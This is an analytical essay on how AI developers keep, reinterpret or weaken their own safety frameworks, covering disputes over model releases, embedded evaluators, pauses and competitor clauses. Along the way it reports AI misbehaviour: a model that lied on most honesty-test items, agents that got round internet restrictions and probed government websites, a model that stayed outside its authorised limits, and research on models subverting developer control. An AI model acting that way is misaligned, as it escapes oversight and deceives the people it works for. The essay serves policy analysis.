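A framework is hardest to keep to when a finished model is ready for release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three disputes recorded by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies. The Midas Project is the accuser in these disputes, so its account gives one side.

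OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and classified it as having a high capability in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's framework this classification also required safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but later in the report acknowledged that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

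OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Steven Adler and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, the rule gives little protection, because the safeguards depend on a finding that the company cannot reliably make. Anthropic's policy handled the same kind of uncertainty the opposite way, requiring the stronger safeguards for Opus 4 until the company could show that the model did not need them.

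On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for this update.

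A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Google later said that its further safety evaluations had also confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

That inference is plausible but unproven. A reasoning mode can raise a model's score by giving it more time to work on each problem. The first reply is weak in any case, because the framework's condition is an increase in performance, regardless of the underlying model. The second reply is stronger, because Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind does not commit to publishing its evaluation results. If it did run the extra tests, it may have kept to its framework without publishing the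 results.

**Grok Code Fast 1.** In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually precise rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it writes and runs code than when it only answers questions. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49 percent of the time, just within the limit.

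This is the clearest apparent breach of the three, since the rule as Gallagher describes it covered any model. It is also the easiest for an outsider to find, because xAI had chosen a number and a public test. Outsiders could hardly show that a company had broken a promise only to keep risk at an "acceptable" level. Counting breaches therefore makes precise frameworks look worse than vague ones, which gives developers a reason not to copy a rival's numerical threshold.

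In each case the company interpreted its own rule. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release, although California law now allows fines when a large developer violates its framework.

Gallagher does not accuse Anthropic of a similar breach, but she objects that it changed its rules by dropping the promise to pause and writing a separate, thinner framework to comply with the California law. She also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP, as saying that the stricter rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. A developer that gave in to such pressure could conclude that its model was below the threshold, and it would appear to have kept to its framework unless outsiders could repeat the tests.

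## Do rivals copy safety steps that cost money or time?

Rivals often adopt expensive or time-consuming safety steps in a weaker form, and usually when they also have their own reasons. By late 2026, several leading developers were letting outsiders examine their models, blocking requests about biological weapons and limiting access to models that are good at hacking. A company's own test results, its own accidents or government pressure explain most of these moves at least as well as a competitor's example does. The clearest exception is Sam Altman's promise in September 2026, in reply to Dario Amodei, that OpenAI would match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Two months later, OpenAI delivered less than he had promised.

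### Outside testing

Outside testing costs a developer little money. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its reviews, and the companies give it free access to their models. The developer's main risk is that the tester will publish something embarrassing.

OpenAI adopted outside testing at least as early as Anthropic. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as among the first to sign voluntary agreements with the American and British governments' AI testing bodies.

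In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both had relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but it saw some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially a willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but less good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training.

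The exchange needed both companies to agree, so neither was following the other. But each got a public account of its weaknesses from its closest competitor, which could push it to improve. Both said that their newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did better, though that does not show that the exchange caused the improvement.

Outside review then spread to more companies. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025. From February 2026 it examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models produce before answering. xAI was not included. METR ran the exercise, so the other three may have joined because METR asked them, not because Anthropic had gone first. METR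 also lists an earlier review about OpenAI's gpt-oss model.

Google has worked on a different problem, which is how to let someone test a model without either side revealing its secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes methods that keep the test questions hidden from the developer. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote of one such arrangement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expected it to matter most for cybersecurity and government tests, where a leaked question could be dangerous. If rivals adopt this method, Google will have been the safety leader in this case.

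Anthropic has also faced criticism. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly complained that Anthropic's tests were not good enough to rule out a dangerous ability to automate AI research. In May 2026, METR (2026) made a related complaint about the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up in research.

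Criticism like this can raise standards, though it runs in the opposite direction from the one Anthropic's account emphasises. Publishing a detailed risk report gives competitors something specific to attack, which a developer can avoid by publishing nothing. One developer's openness might therefore lead a rival to improve, but it can also give that rival a reason not to publish.

### Filters against biological weapons

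The classifiers that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 cost more than an outside test because they run in every conversation. In July OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as having "High" biological and chemical capability and applied the safeguards this designation required.

OpenAI applied its rule in July, two months after Anthropic released Opus 4, but had adopted it five weeks before that release, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025). The framework defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a model with such a capability. Two months would also have been little time to design, build and test a system of this kind. Probably OpenAI was not copying Anthropic, and both companies' models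 became worryingly good at biology at about the same time, so each company followed its own framework.

Anthropic's example may still have influenced OpenAI's decision. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement, and Anthropic had just chosen to act on inconclusive evidence. If OpenAI had demanded firmer proof two months later, it would have looked careless by comparison. The best evidence would be internal records of when OpenAI began work on its safeguards and whether anyone mentioned Opus 4 when making the decision.

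The same doubt applies to the classifiers at other companies that Anthropic has credited to the race to the top. A developer whose model reaches the danger level a few months after Anthropic's will install its classifier a few months after Anthropic did, whether or not it pays attention to Anthropic.

These filters do little for paying customers. Someone using Claude to write software doesn't noticeably benefit from a classifier that stops a stranger from making a pathogen, and a biologist may find it a nuisance. If OpenAI did match Anthropic here, customer demand probably wasn't the reason.

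### Limited release of models that can hack

Holding a finished model back from most customers delays the income from it and gives competitors time to sell something similar. Anthropic held back Mythos in the first half of 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic waited until June to offer the public Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards.

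OpenAI and Google followed within months. In September, OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of its Astra model to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). At the end of the month, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, also with restricted initial access (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026).

On timing alone, this is better evidence of a race to the top than the biological filters. Three competing developers made similar sacrifices in the same year, and Anthropic went first. However, the US government intervened before the other two acted. Within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security, and the government later placed similar restrictions on Sol, an OpenAI model. By September, any American developer could expect the government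 to intervene if it put a model with strong hacking abilities on general sale.

OpenAI also had its own rules. It had treated a coding model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, and its 2025 framework set stricter terms for the next level, "Critical", where it placed Astra. Google's motive is harder to judge, because companies also limit early access for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

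Hacking threatens AI developers' own customers more directly than biological weapons do. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Mythos had revealed a risk of disruption to the financial sector and critical infrastructure. Banks and software companies are among the largest buyers of AI. A developer that sold a model with powerful hacking abilities to anyone who wanted it would endanger these customers, and they could take their business elsewhere. Every developer therefore has a commercial reason to hold such a model back, whether or not a competitor does so first.

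### The promise to let evaluators in

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, restated Anthropic's aim of making safety "something on which AI companies compete", and then argued that this was no longer enough. He wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

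1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
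3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Of the three steps Amodei proposed, Anthropic could take only the first alone, and he committed the company to doing so. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too. This is the most direct evidence in this history that one developer's announcement led to a competitor's, because Altman was answering a specific proposal and adopted its terms.

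Evaluators who work inside a company see its trade secrets and may publish damaging findings. Embedding them also takes money and trained people. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after the essay, reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

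Accenture was an awkward first choice as an embedded evaluator. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Accenture and Anthropic had run a joint business group since December 2025, and that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds.

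Anthropic and OpenAI then each negotiated for a large say over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets, Reuters reported in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a republished Reuters report, cites a person familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic had since become more open.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that OpenAI had signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which examines how companies test their models; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings.

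| | Anthropic (METR) | OpenAI (four assessors) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from promise to start or signed agreement | 33 days | 65 days |
| People | Six METR staff | Six from Apollo Research, plus teams from the other three |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Models, data and documents chosen for each project |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and most talks with staff whom OpenAI has not approved |
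| Publication | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | Varies. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

The table makes the company look slightly better than it should, because METR is Anthropic's best case. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of the company's three tiers of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

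OpenAI's projects are narrower and mostly short. Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, and whether the company would notice. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, with a second project of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest to date that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers.

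Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called these reasonable projects with credible partners, but said they offer nothing like the access employees have. He also noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, similarly argued that conversations with employees reveal problems an outsider would not think to look for.

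Apollo Research cannot publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the researchers can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. It is a protection because readers will at least learn when OpenAI refused to confirm a finding.

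Some of the critics have a stake in the matter. OpenAI fired three safety employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. In November Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, was equally harsh in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). But the critics' main complaints rest on terms that OpenAI and its assessors published themselves.

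OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That fairly describes a pilot, but it does not explain why Altman used the phrase "employee-like access" in September.

It is also less clear why OpenAI made its November announcement than why Altman made his September promise. OpenAI wrote that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord that leading AI companies signed on 29 September, and it did not mention Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced the company to act, and noted that California had sued OpenAI days earlier over its safety failures. The lawsuit came too late to start the process, because OpenAI had already said in October that it was finalising the contracts. The accord is a more plausible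 influence, though it came 17 days after Altman's promise.

OpenAI had also given outsiders some access before Anthropic made its offer. After a serious incident involving its AI agents in July, OpenAI let researchers from METR and another non-profit work on site for a total of six days. METR began investigating incidents at Anthropic only later, so Anthropic followed OpenAI in the narrower practice of inviting outsiders in after an incident.

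Anthropic's arrangement has already shown how deep access can hurt a company. In November METR published an investigation into how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks, but the report still alarmed many readers. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. A competitor deciding how much access to give METR now knows that METR may publish a similar conclusion about it.

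### Did one company's pause lead to another's?

Of the safety steps considered here, stopping work sets a developer back the most, because it loses time while its competitors continue. Several companies stopped work in the summer and autumn of 2026.

| When | Company | What it stopped | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | OpenAI | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that its tests had missed |
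| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for its latest models, for two weeks | An incident involving its own agents |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Incidents involving its own models |
| September | OpenAI | Training and other work that let its most capable models use tools | New incidents involving its own agents |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the July pause. The company had given a few staff a model that could work on a problem for a long time. Its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, so OpenAI withdrew it and used the failures to build new tests. Accounts of the later pauses appear in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and a Press Trust of India report, *OpenAI pauses training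 of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Amodei's essay can't have caused the first three pauses, because they all began before he published it. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August and Anthropic described its own on 31 August, so if either company was copying the other, it was more likely Anthropic. But Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own a month before, and these are enough to explain its pause.

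OpenAI's September pause came two weeks after Amodei's essay, and his call may have made the decision easier to defend to staff and investors, but the incidents explain it better. Press Trust of India tied the pause to an agent that got round restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press tied it to OpenAI agents that probed US government websites, which would also have given the company a reason to worry about officials. OpenAI also shelved a planned October release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

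These pauses look more like a response to accidents than a race to the top. A company that loses control of its own agents learns something new about its models and has a strong reason to stop until it has fixed the fault. A competitor can learn the same lesson without having the accident itself. If OpenAI's trouble in July made Anthropic more careful in August, one company's failure raised another's safety effort. Anthropic's theory of change doesn't account for this, because it relies on rivals copying good practice.

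AI developers have expressed support for a joint slowdown but have done little to bring one about. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that every such call depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that each could verify. No company offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

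Such support can mean little. Elon Musk replied to Amodei's September essay that "Dario is right", but then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg was more openly sceptical. Three days after the essay, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He seems to think each company can decide for itself when to wait.

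Zuckerberg's position fits the events of that summer better than Amodei's does, since every pause was one company's decision about its own models. The weakness of his position is that stopping after an accident does not protect against one too large to recover from, and a company will not stop at all if it has not noticed its problem.

Governments gave the companies little help with a joint slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Donald Trump rejected the idea, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Chinese leader Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

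### Who rewards a company for matching?

Amodei's best evidence that competition spreads good practice comes from recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he wrote, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

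This mechanism is specific, and it is plausible because AI developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. It is also a chief executive's claim about his own company's influence, without names or dates that an outsider could check. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, added that people who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so a rival may overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. That mistake does no harm to safety if the rival then improves its practices.

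Competition for recruits probably does most to spread safety practices that researchers can see and care about before joining, such as a safety team's budget or freedom to publish. OpenAI's embedded evaluators are a useful test of this, because the three employees it dismissed have publicly told other researchers that the company is retreating from its promise. If talented people turn down OpenAI and tell it that this is why, its terms for evaluators should improve in 2027.

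There is less evidence that customers will pay for safety. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for its mission. The most public example is its dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's model without restrictions. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

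On the other hand, caution has not ruined Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that the company was winning the AI race, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI "at its own game". This shows that a developer can be relatively careful and still succeed, which was half of what Amodei said he set out to prove. But customers may have chosen Claude because they thought it wrote better software, rather than because Anthropic was careful.

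Customers have the most reason to reward a company for fixing faults they would notice themselves. The incidents of 2026 exposed one such fault, which is that agents can ignore their instructions. The incidents mostly harmed organisations other than the developers, but such an agent could just as easily damage a paying customer's systems, so competition may lead developers to fix the problem. Buyers get no similar benefit from filters against biological weapons.

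Investors can push a company toward safety or away from it. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described a tension between the company's warnings and its need to convince investors that it will keep growing. xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Shareholders might value a company that avoids lawsuits and bans, but they are also paying for rapid progress. Karpf pointed out that a call to slow down came from the leading company, which would gain the most if everyone kept their current positions. Some readers suspected a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale. Altman's quick promise required almost nothing of OpenAI on the day he made it, and it kept Anthropic from being the only company with evaluators inside.

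Officials have most clearly affected what companies did. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market within days, and OpenAI justified its embedded assessments by citing the White House accord. Officials can also reward companies for matching a rival's safety steps in a way that customers cannot, because they can ask every developer for the same thing at once. A company that gives evaluators full access on its own risks a damaging report while its rivals disclose nothing, but that disadvantage largely disappears if all of them have to accept the same scrutiny.

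## Does one developer's retreat spread to the others?

Weaker promises spread among the leading AI developers between 2024 and 2026, but Anthropic's best-known retreat came late in that period. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta already had frameworks under which they could skip a safeguard because of what other companies were doing. No rival is known to have cited Anthropic's decision as a reason for loosening its own promises.

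### How competitor clauses work

A competitor clause is a passage in a safety framework that lets a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. It usually rests on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Suppose one company releases a model that will help anyone make a nerve agent. If a second company blocks the same information, it may lose customers, and an attacker can still use the first company's model. A competitor clause lets the second company decide that blocking the information is no longer worth the risk of losing customers.

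| Date | Framework | How rivals affect the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, first RSP | Anthropic might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. |
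| February 2025 | Meta, first framework | Meta would stop work only on a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Google DeepMind's use of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | OpenAI might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. |
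| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Anthropic promises its strongest safeguards only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards too. |

Anthropic moved first, with two early exception clauses. GovAI quotes both, which appeared in a footnote. The 2023 exception was so narrow that it would probably never have applied, and Anthropic ignored rivals' language models when it measured the danger of its own. The 2024 version largely reversed this, because an ordinary competitor with weak protections was now enough to trigger the exception. If Anthropic used the exception, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

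The other three companies followed within six months. OpenAI's clause is the most similar to Anthropic's, since both apply when a rival reaches a dangerous level of capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI may have borrowed the idea. But the companies all faced the same competitors, so each could have concluded independently that a strict promise might put it at a disadvantage.

OpenAI also attached stricter conditions than Anthropic had. To weaken its safeguards, it would have to rigorously confirm that the rival's system had changed the risk, judge that weakening them would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, publicly announce the decision, and stay more protective than the rival.

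Meta's test is whether its model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so a Meta model would not meet it if a rival's equally dangerous model already made the attack possible. Google DeepMind's "marginal risk" language is looser than OpenAI's clause because it does not depend on one identifiable event. Google DeepMind also set apart some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic made that distinction central to its own policy a year later, so if either company copied the other, it was Anthropic.

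### Why small increases add up

Even if each use of a competitor clause is reasonable, the total risk can keep rising. Suppose each new model may add 10 percent to the risk already on the market, and the new total becomes the baseline for the next release. If five companies each release two models that add the full 10 percent, each company can truthfully say that none of its releases added more than 10 percent to the existing risk, but the total will have grown to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its original level.

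A fixed threshold for total risk prevents this. If the threshold is 110 percent of the original level, the first release uses up the whole allowed increase, and later models must have safeguards good enough to keep them from adding any more risk.

The 10 percent figure is invented, and real developers would not all use their full allowance. But nobody can measure a model's risk that precisely. Anthropic's weapons-planning test of Claude Opus 4 used groups of eight to ten people, far too few to detect a 10 percent difference. A company could easily add more risk than it intended and still believe its contribution was small.

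OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival gives some protection, because it keeps the two companies from undercutting each other in turn. If OpenAI's safeguards have a strength of 10 and the rival's have a strength of 6, OpenAI may weaken its safeguards to 7, but the rival cannot use that to justify going below 6, since OpenAI is still stricter. If the rival cuts its safeguards to 3 for its own reasons, however, OpenAI may go down to 4. The least careful company with a comparable model therefore determines how far every company with such a clause may lower its safeguards.

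One part of Anthropic's current policy uses a fixed baseline, so a rival's dangerous model from 2026 does not make Anthropic's next one look safer. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it can replace scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The baseline is used only to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's unilateral plan for a model that has crossed it is less demanding than its recommendations for the industry.

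### Smaller retreats before 2026

Competitor clauses are not the only way a framework can weaken. A company can also rewrite a rule as it gets close to having to obey it. Anthropic lists its own revisions, with its reasons, in the changelog of the current policy:

- *October 2024.* It allowed up to six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, instead of three, because the shorter interval left its teams too little time to develop better tests. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and spread would lead to further testing, and no longer automatically to stronger safeguards.
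- *March 2025.* It dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built a model at the current one.
- *May 2025.* It excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard.

The reasons are plausible. Anthropic argued, for instance, that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that few of its employees would be able to steal one. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has corrected a bad rule or relaxed a good one because the deadline was near. OpenAI's April 2025 revision raises the same difficulty, because it removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, although OpenAI had rated models on it since 2023.

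### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were late, Anthropic was supposed to wait for them whatever its rivals did, though a footnote allowed an exception. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment.

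Anthropic argues that AI safety is a collective-action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. The danger to society comes from all developers together. If one pauses to build safeguards while the rest continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that pauses also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, so its pause could leave the world less safe.

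Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", and the July 2026 version still contains that sentence. So Anthropic gave up the commitment because it expected to have to choose between pausing and falling behind, before any rival had forced that choice.

The argument also depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the front. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who complains that Anthropic said in autumn 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place". But Mowshowitz reads Amodei's November essay as an admission that a company can lead a race to the top from second place, or from a tie for first. If that is right, a pause that made Anthropic lose a narrow lead would do less damage than the February argument implies.

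The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the overall danger from its models, and keep a public Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it describes as ambitious but not binding.

Anthropic moved some of the harder measures from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. The clearest example is Security Level 4, a standard from the research institute RAND that is meant to stop even state-backed attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic now recommends roughly that level to all developers of the most dangerous models, but does not promise to reach it unilaterally.

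GovAI explains the shift as a change in Anthropic's starting point. Previously, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic therefore no longer needs to ask for an exception to use weaker safeguards when a rival won't cooperate.

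Anthropic can also justify a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the Risk Report. The report must then compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These conditions make it harder to use the argument quietly, but they don't limit the total risk.

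### The promises in Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In the current version they are:

- *Anthropic in the lead.* If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
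- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will delay its own models until it can.
- *General upleveling.* If a competitor has a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well. It will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

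The upleveling clause puts a race to the top in writing, because it commits Anthropic to respond when a rival improves its safeguards. GovAI called it a valuable addition and encouraged other companies to copy it. The clause covers only safeguards that are no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the rival. Anthropic also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguard is better, and the policy contains no general requirement to publish that judgement, so outsiders might never know if it considered a safeguard and rejected it.

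Neither of Anthropic's two promises to delay applies if it has a close competitor with weak safeguards, because it then has no clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong protection. This is also the situation in which a race to the bottom is most likely. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might pause in other cases too, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but this leaves the decision to its executives.

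By November 2026 the gap mattered in practice. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic relied on the second condition and based its finding on future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not consider its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

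METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

Anthropic had changed the definition in July, making the threshold harder to reach. Under the revised rule, AI could be doing a large share of the research without the company crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress was not speeding up. Anthropic still declared four months later that it had reached the threshold, which counts against the suspicion that it rewrites its thresholds purely to avoid them.

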